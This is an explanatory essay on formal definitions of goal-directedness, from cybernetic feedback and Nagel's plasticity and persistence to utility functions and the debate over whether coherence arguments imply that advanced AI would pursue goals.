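# Formal definitions of goal-directedness, and whether intelligent behaviour is game-like

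## What do "goal-directed" and "game" mean?

A system is goal-directed if its behaviour aims at some outcome. A mouse running towards cheese and a chess player are both goal-directed, and many writers say a thermostat is too. Since the 1940s, engineers, biologists, philosophers, economists and computer scientists have tried to define goal-directedness formally. Their definitions differ on what a goal is, and therefore on which things have one.

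Can a single definition cover every goal-directed process, from the growth of an embryo to the writing of an article? And is every intelligent activity a game, as game theory's description of people, animals and firms as "players" might suggest? Both questions require defining some terms first, especially "game", which has two largely unrelated technical meanings.

### A mouse and some cheese

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple example that illustrates most of the terms. A mouse stands in the middle of a grid, with a piece of cheese to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse observes where the cheese is, moves left or right, and either gets the cheese or doesn't.

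The mouse is the system, the thing whose behaviour is in question. The environment is everything outside the system that its actions affect and from which it receives information. The boundary between them is partly a choice. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats anything the system cannot change at will as part of the environment, including an animal's muscles and sense organs, and therefore the mouse's own legs.

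A policy is a rule that gives the system's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation it can meet. "Go towards the cheese", "always go left" and "toss a coin" are all policies. Because a policy also covers situations that have never come up, someone who has only watched the mouse with cheese on its left cannot tell whether its policy is "go towards the cheese" or "always go left".

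A utility function assigns each outcome a number, which is higher for outcomes the system prefers. MacDermott and colleagues use +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. These numbers need not measure pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains that many theorists want the concept to apply to a bee or a firm as readily as to a person, so they base utility on what an agent consistently acts to bring about.

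If only the ranking of outcomes matters, any numbers in the right order will do. When outcomes depend on chance, the sizes of the numbers matter too, because a policy's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. A mouse that goes towards the cheese three times in four has an expected utility of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.5. A mouse that never misses scores 1, and one that chooses at random scores 0. A mouse that always goes left also scores 0, since the cheese is there half the time, so two different policies can have the same expected utility. The scale is still arbitrary, since doubling every utility or adding ten to each doesn't change the ranking of the policies.

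Most behaviour takes more than one move. In a longer version of the example, the cheese is at the far left or far right, and the mouse knows neither its own position nor the cheese's. It smells which direction the cheese is in, takes a step, and repeats. The history is the full sequence of situations and actions up to a given point, and a policy may depend on all of it. For example, a mouse that remembers smelling cheese to the left could keep going left after the smell has faded.

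In problems of this kind, it is often convenient to give the system a number at each step, called a reward. The system's task is to collect the largest total reward it can. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a robot in a maze that receives −1 for every step before it escapes, so the fastest way out has the highest total. The choice of reward matters because a chess program rewarded for taking pieces may find ways to take them and lose the game. The same chapter proposes the "reward hypothesis" that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of one numerical signal. This strong claim does not follow from the definition of reward.

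### Reaching a goal, having a function, representing a goal

Having a goal is different from reaching it. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, the philosopher of biology Samir Okasha (2022) describes a salmon swimming towards the stream where it was born, which has dried up. The salmon's behaviour has a goal although there is no longer anything to reach. Okasha counts this against any attempt to define goals by feedback alone. Something can also reach the same end state every time without having a goal, as a marble does when it rolls down the side of a bowl and comes to rest at the bottom. The philosopher Ernest Nagel, whose work Okasha reviews, wanted a definition that would exclude the marble.

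A goal is also different from a function. Any evolved trait can have a function, but only processes and behaviours, and the organisms that carry them out, can have goals. Okasha observes that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is.

Even when a behaviour has both a goal and a function, the two can differ. The philosopher Larry Wright gave the example of freshwater plankton that change their depth over the day, which keeps the light around them roughly constant. Experiments with lamps can show that the plankton follow light. Wright took the function to be a steady supply of oxygen; Okasha thinks escape from predators is a likelier benefit. On either account, natural selection favoured the behaviour for a benefit that is only correlated with the light.

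A harder question is whether a goal-directed system must also represent its goal, in a mind or in some simpler inner state. Animal cognition researchers often reserve "goal-directed" for behaviour that comes from a mental representation of the goal. By that standard, a rat navigating a maze may be goal-directed but an insect flying towards a lamp is not, though biologists such as Ernst Mayr would have called both goal-directed.

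Okasha describes two tests that the psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed for the narrower sense. In the first, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and an experimenter then conditions the rat against that food. If the rat keeps pressing, the pressing is a habit. In the second, the experimenter makes the food depend on a different action, and the rat has to learn that the cause has changed. Dickinson argues that rats pass both tests. Okasha finds the second too strict, since an animal might act on something like beliefs and desires without being able to work out what causes what.

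Appearances are a poor guide to whether behaviour is goal-directed. Portia spiders make long detours to reach their prey, losing sight of it on the way. They seem to survey the ground before they set off, but experiments found no planning. The spider turns according to the horizontal lines in its field of vision, and this simple rule takes it round the obstacle.

In the broad sense, then, a system can be goal-directed without representing anything. Okasha suspects that an inner representation of the goal is the best candidate for something that all goal-directed processes share, but that claim needs an argument, and a definition that required representation would assume it.

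### What a definition has to do

Five expectations recur in writing on goal-directedness, and they serve as tests for any proposed definition.

1. The range of possible goals must have limits. Take any behaviour at all, and give a utility of 1 to exactly that behaviour and 0 to everything else. The system now "maximises utility", whatever it did. If such a function counts as a goal, everything has one and the word is idle.
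2. Knowing the goal should help to explain and predict what the system does, and should help more than a mechanical description would. This idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and goals the "intentional stance".
3. A goal-directed system should adapt when its circumstances change. Move the cheese, and the mouse should change course.
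4. The more goal-directed a system is, the further ahead the consequences that guide it should lie. Almost all the support for this comes from research on the risks of advanced AI; in psychology and philosophy a mouse that reckons only with its next step can be fully goal-directed.
5. Skill should matter in a limited way. A system needs some minimum of ability, or its goal would never show, but beyond that a weak chess player aims at winning just as a strong one does. Efficiency is different: a more goal-directed system should waste less effort on the way.

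These are intuitions, and a good definition might overrule one of them. They also conflict with each other. A thermostat adapts to an open window but has no foresight. The demand for efficiency fits poorly with the salmon example, in which the behaviour has a goal even though the effort is entirely wasted. It is also unclear whether goal-directedness should come in degrees along one scale, since a system could adapt well but have poor foresight, and there is no obvious way to weigh one against the other.

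### Strategic games

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave game theory its first general mathematical form in 1944. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* notes that the theory grew out of the study of parlour games but now has little to do with them. Formally, a game consists of two or more players, with a set of strategies and a payoff function for each. A strategy is a complete plan that specifies what the player will do at every point where they might have to choose, much as a policy does for the mouse. A player's payoff is the number their utility function assigns to the outcome, which depends on every player's strategy.

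The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a fugitive who must cross a river by one of three bridges. One bridge is safe. Falling rocks make the next one deadly 10% of the time, and cobras make the last one deadly 20% of the time. An armed pursuer waits on the far bank and will shoot the fugitive if she has picked the same bridge. Give the fugitive a utility of 1 for getting across and 0 for dying, and his expected utility is simply his chance of survival:

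| Fugitive crosses at | Pursuer at safe bridge | Pursuer at rocky bridge | Pursuer at cobra bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bridge | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rocky bridge | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Cobra bridge | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

Without the pursuer, the fugitive would take the safe bridge. This is called a parametric choice, because rocks and cobras do not respond to his reasoning. When the pursuer is there, the safe bridge is best unless she expects him to take it, and what she expects depends on what she thinks he will expect.

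A situation is strategic when each player's result depends on what the others choose. The bare formal definition of a game also includes two mice in separate boxes, each with its own cheese, because there are two players with strategies and payoffs. The term "strategic game" is more useful if it excludes such cases. A lone mouse is then not in a game. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) adds a second mouse to the example. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, its best move depends on whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell.

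### Games in Suits's sense

In *What Is a Game?*, the philosopher Bernard Suits (1967) contrasts games with work, in which a person looks for the most efficient available means to an end. Golfers hit a ball towards a hole with a stick when it would be easier to carry it there, but within the rules they use as few strokes as they can. A sloppy golfer is no more of a player than a careful one, so Suits looked for the difference between games and work in the rules and in people's reasons for accepting them.

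Rules that limit a person's means are not enough to make a game, as one of Suits's stories shows. Professor Threat is about to murder the sleeping Professor Snooze. A rescuer has a loaded pistol, but he believes that killing is always wrong, so he runs to wrest Threat's weapon away and arrives too late. He is not playing a game. Suppose instead that he has no objection to killing Threat but chooses non-lethal means only for the sake of the activity this restriction creates. For Suits, he is then playing a game, though a repellent one. His movements could be the same in both cases, but his reason for accepting the limit is different.

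Suits defines playing a game as trying to bring about a specific state of affairs using only the means that the rules permit. The rules must permit fewer means than would otherwise be available, and the player must accept this restriction solely because it makes the activity possible. It must be possible to describe the state of affairs without referring to winning, such as a ball in a hole or a king that cannot escape. A cheat can bring about that state but cannot win, because winning means bringing it about within the rules.

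Suits (1973) later called the player's acceptance of the rules the "lusory attitude", from the Latin *ludus*, a game. Reiland, in *Squid Games and the Lusory Attitude*, quotes Suits's short definition of playing a game, a "voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In Suits's later full definition, the rules must also forbid more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones, though the player can still be as efficient as the rules allow.

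This definition does not require an opponent. Suits imagines a person in a labyrinth who wants to get out, but only by walking, and who declines a friend's offer of a lift by helicopter. The walker is playing a game in Suits's sense, with no other player. The fugitive at the river is in a strategic game but not in one of Suits's games, because he has accepted no restriction for the sake of the activity and would gladly take a helicopter. Chess between two people who enjoy it is a game in both senses, and the lone mouse is not in a game in either sense, so neither sense of "game" includes the other.

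The claim that every intelligent activity is a game can therefore mean two things. In the strategic sense, it means that every intelligent activity involves another player whose choices matter, so a defender of the claim has to identify one even for a mouse alone with its cheese. In Suits's sense, it means that intelligent creatures always accept unnecessary limits for the sake of the activity, which seems false of most paid work. Yet in "Is Life a Game We Are Playing?", an article published in the same year as his definition, Suits argued that life itself might be a game.

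## Is a goal an end state that a system keeps returning to?

Some definitions of a goal are based only on how a system moves, without reference to minds or preferences. A state is the system's goal if the system reaches it from many starting points and gets back on course after a disturbance. The idea appeals to biologists because it doesn't require conscious purpose or require the future to influence the past. The obvious difficulty is that a ball in a bowl also meets this definition.

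### Steering by the error

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that would forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this work led to an essay they wrote with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) classifies behaviour without reference to what goes on inside the thing that behaves.

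They call behaviour active if the object itself supplies the energy for its response, and passive if all the energy comes from the immediate input, as with a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target has such a final condition. A clock's behaviour has no purpose in this sense, although its maker had one, because the clock runs in an orderly way without moving towards any final condition.

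Rosenblueth and his co-authors call purposeful behaviour "teleological" when the remaining error controls it. A target-seeking torpedo detects how far its course is off the target, turns to reduce the difference, and checks again. Engineers call this negative feedback because the signal counteracts the error. A machine chasing a moving light can overshoot, receive a stronger signal to turn back, overshoot further the other way, and swing more and more widely until it misses. Rosenblueth and his co-authors noticed the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

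The essay ties purpose to negative feedback less strictly than later writers often suggest. It includes a class of purposeful behaviour without feedback, such as a snake's strike at a frog, which is too fast for the snake to correct. But it also claims that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need negative feedback. These claims are consistent only if a signal from the frog before the strike is enough for purpose, while teleology in the narrow sense needs correction during the action.

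The energy condition rules out the ball in the bowl. A ball rolling back to the bottom spends only the energy that someone's push gave it, so its behaviour is passive and cannot count as purposeful. However, Rosenblueth and colleagues also list a bird's soaring flight as passive, because the energy stays in the air currents. By this condition, a buzzard soaring in search of prey would not be behaving purposefully until it flapped its wings.

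### Matching the response to the circumstances

Gerd Sommerhoff, who developed his theory in *Analytical Biology* (1950), wanted a definition that did not depend on any particular mechanism. *A Sharper Image* (2020) describes his notion of goal-directedness as an objective property that observers can establish by watching a system over time, without supposing hidden mental states. He called the central relation "directive correlation". The mouse and its cheese show how it works:

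1. Choose a later event as the candidate goal, here the mouse's getting the cheese.
2. Take the state of the surroundings and the system's response at one earlier moment. Here these are the cheese's side and the mouse's move, and only left with left and right with right lead to the goal.
3. Find a still earlier event that affects both. Sommerhoff's name for it is the "coenetic variable", and here it is the experimenter's choice of where to put the cheese.
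4. Vary that event. If the surroundings and the response change together, so that every resulting combination leads to the goal while mismatched ones would not, the two are directively correlated with respect to that goal.

A mouse that always goes left fails the last step, even on days when it eats. The snake passes without needing to correct its aim mid-strike, because the frog's position before the strike determines both where the frog is during the strike and where the snake aims. The definition also allows degrees of goal-directedness, since the match may hold over a wide or narrow range of variations.

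Sommerhoff added that the system must be physically able to respond differently. A mouse can turn left when the cheese is on the right, but a ball on the side of a bowl has no such freedom, because its position and the bowl's shape determine the force on it. According to *A Sharper Image*, he also required the result to be improbable in advance, an idea that later writers quantified.

### Many routes to one result

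Nagel and his fellow philosopher Richard Braithwaite relied on two criteria, plasticity and persistence, which Tugby (2024) summarises in *The property of goal-directedness*. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. It is persistent if, within some range of disturbances, it compensates to stay on a path to the outcome. A falcon is plastic because it can set off towards its prey from anywhere in a field, and persistent because it changes course when the prey does.

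The same criteria cover systems that maintain a goal state. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* describes how mammals keep the water content of their blood near 90%. The kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it, and both change their rates when the animal drinks or sweats. The level still fluctuates, so defenders of the approach require only that a system stay near its goal or keep getting closer to it.

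*Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (2014) sets a stricter condition, treating a goal as an attractor, a state that the system never leaves once it enters. This fits the ball better than the mouse, which leaves after eating its cheese. Defining a goal as a state that a system returns to is therefore too narrow, because it covers maintaining body temperature but not a falcon's catch, which is over once it happens.

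### Target states and bits

The AI researcher Alex Flint gives a modern version in *The Ground of Optimization* (2020). An optimising system tends to move into a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set of starting states, even if something disturbs it on the way. The system includes the thing being changed, so in the case of a thermostat it is the thermostat and the room together. This means nobody has to decide in advance which part is the agent.

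Flint accepts that a ball rolling into a valley is an optimising system, but distinguishes it from more interesting ones by asking whether the part that does the optimising can be separated from the part it acts on, and whether a small change would give the system a different target. Turning a thermostat's dial gives it a new target temperature, but no comparably small change would make a ball in a bowl settle at the rim.

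Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI, proposed a measure of how much optimising has taken place, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Rank the possible outcomes from best to worst. Count those at least as good as the one that occurred, and call this number *n*. If there are *N* equally likely outcomes in all, the optimisation power in bits is

log₂(*N* / *n*).

Reaching the best of 1,024 outcomes scores log₂(1,024 / 1) = 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. Each halving of the target's size adds one bit, so reaching any of the best 32 outcomes scores 5 bits.

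This measure depends on the ranking it is given, which makes it similar to the definitions based on utility functions. It also depends on a baseline. If the baseline is that the ball was equally likely to come to rest at any of 1,024 places, reaching the lowest one scores 10 bits. If the baseline includes gravity and the bowl, the ball was certain to end there and the score is zero. For a thermostat, a natural baseline is the same room with the thermostat switched off. The bowl has no matching part to switch off, and Flint's question about separable parts distinguishes the two cases in the same way.

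A single high score may also be luck, since a random draw reaches the best of 1,024 outcomes once in 1,024 tries on average. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, avoids this problem by considering all the starting states together. For example, a football that starts anywhere in the stadium ends up in the goal. If 1,024 equally likely starting states all lead to one final state, uncertainty about the system's state (its entropy) drops from 10 bits to zero. Samengo argues that goal-directed behaviour always corresponds to an open subsystem whose entropy decreases. This criterion excludes lucky draws but includes a ball that loses its energy to friction.

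Four test cases show where the definitions differ:

| Definition | Ball in a bowl | Thermostat with heater | Homing missile | Cat at an empty mousehole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose with negative feedback | No, it is passive | Yes | Yes | No, there is no mouse to send a signal |
| Directive correlation | No, its position fixes the force | Yes | Yes | No, waiting leads to no catch |
| Plasticity and persistence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not on the evidence of this wait |
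| Flint's optimising system | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, the house is not tending towards a catch |
| Optimisation power | High or zero, depending on the baseline | High if the room stays in a narrow band | High if it hits | None so far |

Thermostats and successful missiles are fairly easy to classify. Most people would say that the ball has no goal and the cat has one, but every definition in the table misclassifies at least one of them or leaves it undecided.

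### Can Nagel's condition exclude the ball?

Nagel saw that almost any process that settles into equilibrium is plastic and persistent, so "goal-directed" would be a useless label if those two properties were enough. He therefore also required the variables that govern the system to be independent, meaning that within limits any value of one is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment.

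His example is the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that controls the speed of a steam engine. As the engine speeds up, the arms spread and reduce the steam supply. If the governor is disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, because the two are linked by the way someone built the machine. In a simple pendulum, the restoring force depends on the displacement as a matter of physical law, so nobody can disconnect them.

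It is less clear which variables have to be independent. Bedau tries five readings, and his counterexamples are mostly pendulums:

- Suppose the system needs at least two independent variables of any kind. This excludes the textbook pendulum, but admits one that hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature. Most real pendulums have some such complication.
- Suppose two independent forces must restore the system. Put a magnet under a steel bob, and gravity and magnetism both pull it back, yet the magnet has not given the pendulum a goal.
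- Suppose these forces must also be coordinated. The magnetic pendulum fails, but so do the kidneys and muscles, which each respond to the water in the blood and not to each other.
- Suppose the disturbing forces must be independent of the restoring ones. In a working kidney they are not, because the whole point of the system is to balance one against the other.

To allow for this last problem, Nagel's final version requires disturbing and restoring forces to be independent except for the balance that the system itself brings about. Bedau replies that if the bowl is smashed, the marble no longer rolls back, so its return also depended on how the parts were arranged, just as the engine's steady speed depended on the governor. If dismantling shows that the governor was goal-directed, it also shows that the marble was.

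The independence condition works on idealised cases but not on slightly more complicated ones. Bedau concludes that no purely descriptive condition is enough and that a goal must involve something of value. That is a large step from five failures, particularly as the energy condition of 1943 excludes every pendulum on his list. An engine burns fuel to keep its speed, but none of these pendulums uses its own energy supply to return to rest. Adding the energy condition to Nagel's would leave two problem cases, the soaring bird and the candle flame. The flame meets the energy condition because it consumes fuel, and it recovers from a draught.

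### The cat at the mousehole

Definitions that depend on successful outcomes can't identify the goal of a system that never succeeds. Israel Scheffler's example is a cat crouching in front of a hole from which no mouse emerges, and another is a missile that always overshoots. The philosopher Lowell Nissen, quoted by Tugby, calls these definitions "trial and success" theories. If a definition doesn't require success, however, nothing in the cat's crouching shows whether it is waiting for a mouse or a bird.

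The natural repair is to define the goal by what would have happened. The cat's goal is a mouse if the cat would have chased and caught one had it appeared. Sommerhoff already wrote his definitions in terms of such possibilities, and Tugby thinks this is the best chance of explaining goals by behaviour alone. He then describes how the condition is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a goal.

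This test misses some real goals. Suppose a cat is waiting for a mouse, but whenever one appeared, the cat's owner would bring out a plate of fish that the cat much prefers. The cat would abandon the mouse, so the test gives the wrong answer about what the cat was waiting for. Stipulating that the cat's state of mind stays the same for long enough solves this problem. It does not help with a hawk that tries to kill but, through a systematic fault in its aim, only ever wounds. Everything the hawk does or would do suggests that its goal is to wound.

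The test also credits systems with goals they don't have. If a bowl of cream had appeared, the cat would have gone to it just as persistently, but it was not crouching at the hole for cream. Restricting the test to cases without obstacles helps only if we can define an obstacle. No list of obstacles would be complete, and defining an obstacle as "anything that prevents the outcome" reduces the test to the claim that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it.

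Tugby compares this with an older dispute about properties such as fragility. A glass can be fragile even if it never breaks, and attempts to define fragility by what would happen if someone struck the glass ran into the same kinds of counterexample. Some philosophers concluded that fragility is a real property of the glass, which explains what would happen rather than consisting in it. Tugby suggests treating goal-directedness the same way, as a real power to reach an outcome in varied ways. This view allows for goals that a system never reaches, though he doubts whether it can cover impossible ones. But it gives an observer no new way to tell whether the cat's power is directed at mice or at birds.

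### Fields, survival and mistakes

The biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock look for the source of direction outside the system. In their field theory, a goal-directed thing moves within a larger structure that guides it. For example, a bacterium swimming towards food is inside a chemical gradient much bigger than itself. Its behaviour is persistent because the gradient redirects it when it strays, and plastic because the gradient can guide it from many starting points.

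Within the field, the system needs some freedom to go astray. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, illustrate this with a helium balloon drifting about a room. The balloon determines where its atoms are on average, but each atom can move anywhere inside it. The atoms have this freedom even if physical laws fix every collision, so goal-directedness does not require breaking the laws of nature. Babcock and McShea also apply the account to purely physical systems, which removes the main reason for excluding the ball. The cat is harder to fit into the account because, with no mouse present, the guidance has to come from something like a lingering scent or from inside the cat.

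Many biologists would rather separate living things from everything else. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) object that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour, although the standards for their persistence have different sources. A householder sets the thermostat's standard, whereas a cell has to keep rebuilding the parts that keep it alive, or it dies. On their account, goal-directedness is activity biased towards maintaining the system's own viability. This excludes the ball, and it gives a reason to exclude the flame, which does not make its own wick. The thermostat and the missile would have only goals derived from the people who use them.

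Viability is a very general goal, and a cat's behaviour is more specific. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama connect the two by treating particular goals as temporary attractors in an animal's interaction with its surroundings, linked as means and ends to the animal's maintenance of itself. The cat crouches in order to catch prey and eats in order to live. But mice and birds would keep it alive equally well, so viability alone does not determine which one the cat is hunting. Some goals also do not keep the animal alive. A bee that dies stinging an intruder plainly has a goal, but that goal can be called survival only if it means the colony's survival.

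*Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from the idea that goal-directed activity can go wrong. Blood can clot too late, too much or in the wrong place, whereas a ball that stops halfway down the bowl because of a lump of dirt has made no mistake. The criteria of plasticity and persistence do not capture this difference. As Bedau observes, they imply that if a faulty system reliably holds the wrong state, that state is its goal.

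Hill and colleagues argue that organisms can make mistakes because they respond to markers, physical signs that usually accompany the thing that matters. For example, platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, have no receptor for injury. They react to a short repeated sequence of amino acids on collagen, a protein in the vessel wall that a wound exposes. The same sequence on a fatty plaque can set off a clot where there is no wound, and the clot may block the artery.

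Markers also stop behaviour. An animal eats to nourish its tissues, but nutrients can take hours to reach them, and an animal that ate until then would gorge itself. It stops partly because its stomach stretches, well before its tissues have what they need. This is a problem for the idea that a goal is the state in which the behaviour comes to rest.

The account does better than the others when applied to the cat. The smell and look of the hole are markers for mice, and the cat responds to them whether or not a mouse is inside. If the hole is empty, the cat has made a mistake about mice rather than cream, because no marker for cream prompted it to crouch. A thermostat next to a hot lamp seems to go wrong in much the same way when it lets the room get cold, although Hill and colleagues confine their account to living things.

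They do not claim to have reduced goals to something simpler. Their definition of a marker already includes an object towards which the organism directs its behaviour, so an observer has to know the goal before calling a response mistaken. For clotting and feeding, they can identify the goal from what keeps an organism alive, and they ask readers to grant only that some goals are of this kind. A chess player who sacrifices a queen may also have made a mistake, but we can't judge that without knowing whether the player was trying to win, and we can't work that out from what keeps the player alive.

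## Is having a goal the same as maximising a utility function?

A cat at an empty mousehole prefers catching a mouse to catching nothing, even if no mouse ever comes. If we define a system's goals by what it prefers, it can have goals it never reaches. Economists usually go further and describe preferences with a utility function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives the exact conditions under which this is possible.

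### Four conditions on preferences

The theorem is about preferences between gambles. A gamble gives each of several outcomes some probability, and a certain outcome counts as a gamble with only one result. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, explain the theorem's four axioms with the help of an apple, a banana and some chocolate:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
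- Transitivity: if the agent finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, it finds A at least as good as C.
- Independence: suppose the agent prefers an apple to a banana. It must then also prefer a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to a toss of the same coin for a banana or chocolate, whatever the coin's bias.
- Continuity: suppose the agent likes apples most, bananas next and chocolate least. Some coin, with the right bias, must then make it indifferent between a sure banana and a toss for an apple or chocolate.

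An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks every gamble exactly as the agent does. To construct the function, we can give the apple a utility of 1 and the chocolate 0. If the agent is indifferent between a sure banana and a gamble with a 70% chance of the apple and a 30% chance of the chocolate, the banana's utility is 0.7. By independence, the agent is also indifferent to replacing the banana with that gamble inside a larger one. Every gamble therefore reduces to an overall chance of getting the apple, which equals the gamble's expected utility, and the agent prefers the gamble with the higher chance.

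The numbers here only describe preferences the agent already has, so the agent doesn't have to calculate anything. The axioms also leave open what the agent prefers. A chess player who would rather lose can satisfy them as well as one who would rather win. The axioms require consistency, particularly about risk, and it is not obvious that consistency has much to do with having a goal.

### Every policy maximises some utility function

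Unless the range of possible goals has limits, utility maximisation excludes nothing, and the full argument for this is short.

Take any deterministic policy, meaning one that prescribes a single action in every situation, given the history so far. Call it π. Now define a utility function over complete histories:

U(h) = 1 if every action in the history h is the one that π prescribes at that point, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

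A system that follows π gets a utility of 1 whatever happens. Chance may affect what it observes, but every action it takes in response is the one π prescribes. Its expected utility is therefore 1. Since U never exceeds 1, π maximises expected utility.

This argument works for any policy π, including those of the mouse that goes towards the cheese, the mouse that always goes left, and a robot that only twitches. Policies that involve chance, such as tossing a coin, also maximise a utility function, because every policy maximises a function that gives all histories the same utility.

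Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* gives a version that awards one point for each step at which the action matches the policy. The all-or-nothing version is more reliable when histories can differ in length, because under the step-by-step version a system might score more points by breaking the policy once if that kept it running longer.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem allows any behaviour to count as maximising a utility function over histories if each action leads to one known history. As Shah points out, most of the theorem's axioms concern gambles. Without gambles, the axioms require only that the agent rank histories consistently, and a ranking that puts the history that actually occurred at the top is always consistent.

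### What coherence arguments leave out

Shah was criticising a common argument about advanced AI, which starts from what philosophers call a money pump. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, strongly enough to pay a penny for each swap to a drink she prefers. If she starts with tea, she pays a penny to swap it for cocoa, another to swap the cocoa for coffee, and a third to swap the coffee for tea. She ends up with tea again, having lost three pence.

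According to coherence arguments, which generalise from cases like this, an agent that does not maximise expected utility will sometimes give up things it values for nothing. A highly capable AI system would not do that, so it would maximise expected utility. Many people then conclude that it would pursue a goal, and that this would be dangerous if the goal were even slightly wrong. Shah agrees that a very capable agent would probably look coherent to human observers, but rejects the inference that it would therefore pursue a goal, because a robot that only twitches also maximises expected utility.

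The money pump has the same weakness. The woman may enjoy swapping, and prefer the history with three swaps to the one in which she just drinks her tea. In that case she has lost nothing by her own standards. We can call her trades a mistake only if we assume that she cares about the drink and the money she ends up with.

That assumption is often reasonable. Natural selection favours animals according to the results of their behaviour, and engineers often train AI systems by scoring results, so a system that wastes resources going in circles is unlikely to last. But then the evidence for goal-directedness comes from facts about selection and training. The theorem adds only that a system which already cares about outcomes should be consistent about them.

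Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disagrees with Shah about how much of the argument remains. By goal-directed she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. A related AI Impacts page, *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, grants that coherence rules out no behaviour. Becoming coherent could still tend to make an agent more goal-directed. A squirrel that buries nuts in the morning and scatters them in the afternoon could become consistent by only burying or only scattering, and it would look more purposeful either way. This is plausible, but the example favours the argument because the squirrel's conflicting preferences are already about where the nuts are.

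### Are there any coherence theorems?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes an earlier step. In *There are no coherence theorems*, he argues that no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid choosing "dominated" strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

Thornley reviews the theorems that writers on AI safety usually cite. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem links axioms to a utility function and doesn't involve losses. The same is true of a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, which also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences. "Dutch book" arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem, a result in statistics, concerns dominated policies but assumes that the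 agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Completeness is the weak point. You may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your lost wedding album. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it. But you might still have no preference after the dollar is added. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and it violates completeness.

A gap appears to expose the agent to a money pump. Suppose you have the egg and a dollar, and someone offers to swap them for the album. Since you don't prefer the egg and the dollar to the album, you might accept. Then they offer you just the egg for the album, and you might accept again. You would have lost a dollar for nothing, and this could happen even if you knew both offers in advance.

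You don't have to accept both offers, however. Thornley suggests a rule of never choosing an option you like less than one you have already turned down. Someone who follows it can trade the egg and the dollar for the album, but will then keep the album. He shows that this rule protects an agent from every money pump of this kind. It also never requires the agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices.

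In a discussion below the essay, a critic replies with a small theorem about an agent that has a fixed price for switching between any two possible worlds. If the agent would pay to go from world 1 to world 2, and also from world 2 to world 3, it must require payment to return to world 1. Otherwise someone could move it through the three worlds repeatedly and make a profit each time. Thornley accepts the proof, but notes that it excludes only circular preferences, which is much less than expected utility maximisation requires. The critic accepts that giving every switch a price already assumes completeness. Their remaining disagreement is mainly about how to use the phrase "coherence theorem".

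Shah and Thornley can both be right, even though Shah can fit a utility function to any behaviour and Thornley describes agents that no utility function fits. Thornley means a function that matches the agent's preferences, including any gaps, while Shah means one that matches what the agent does. Whatever you do when you choose between the egg and the album, the trivial function can give it a utility of 1. So you can want things even if no utility function matches your preferences, and finding one that matches your behaviour doesn't show that you want anything.

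### Restricting the utility function

One fix is to limit what utility can depend on. Suppose the only outcomes are "the mouse gets the cheese", with utility *c*, and "the mouse misses it", with utility *m*. A mouse that always goes left gets each outcome half the time, so its expected utility is (*c* + *m*)/2. Going towards the cheese gives *c*, and going away from it gives *m*. Unless the mouse is indifferent to the cheese (*c* = *m*), the average is below the larger of the two, so always going left is never the best policy and the definition now rules out some behaviour.

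But this result depends on what counts as an outcome. If outcomes include where the mouse ends up, a utility of 1 for standing on the left makes "always go left" optimal again. Coarser descriptions can leave out part of a goal, because many real goals concern how things happen. A golfer wants the ball in the hole, but would not be satisfied if a friend dropped it in by hand. A utility function over the ball's final position assigns the same value whether the golfer hits the ball in or the friend drops it in. Utility functions over whole histories can represent the golfer's goal, but they can also make twitching optimal.

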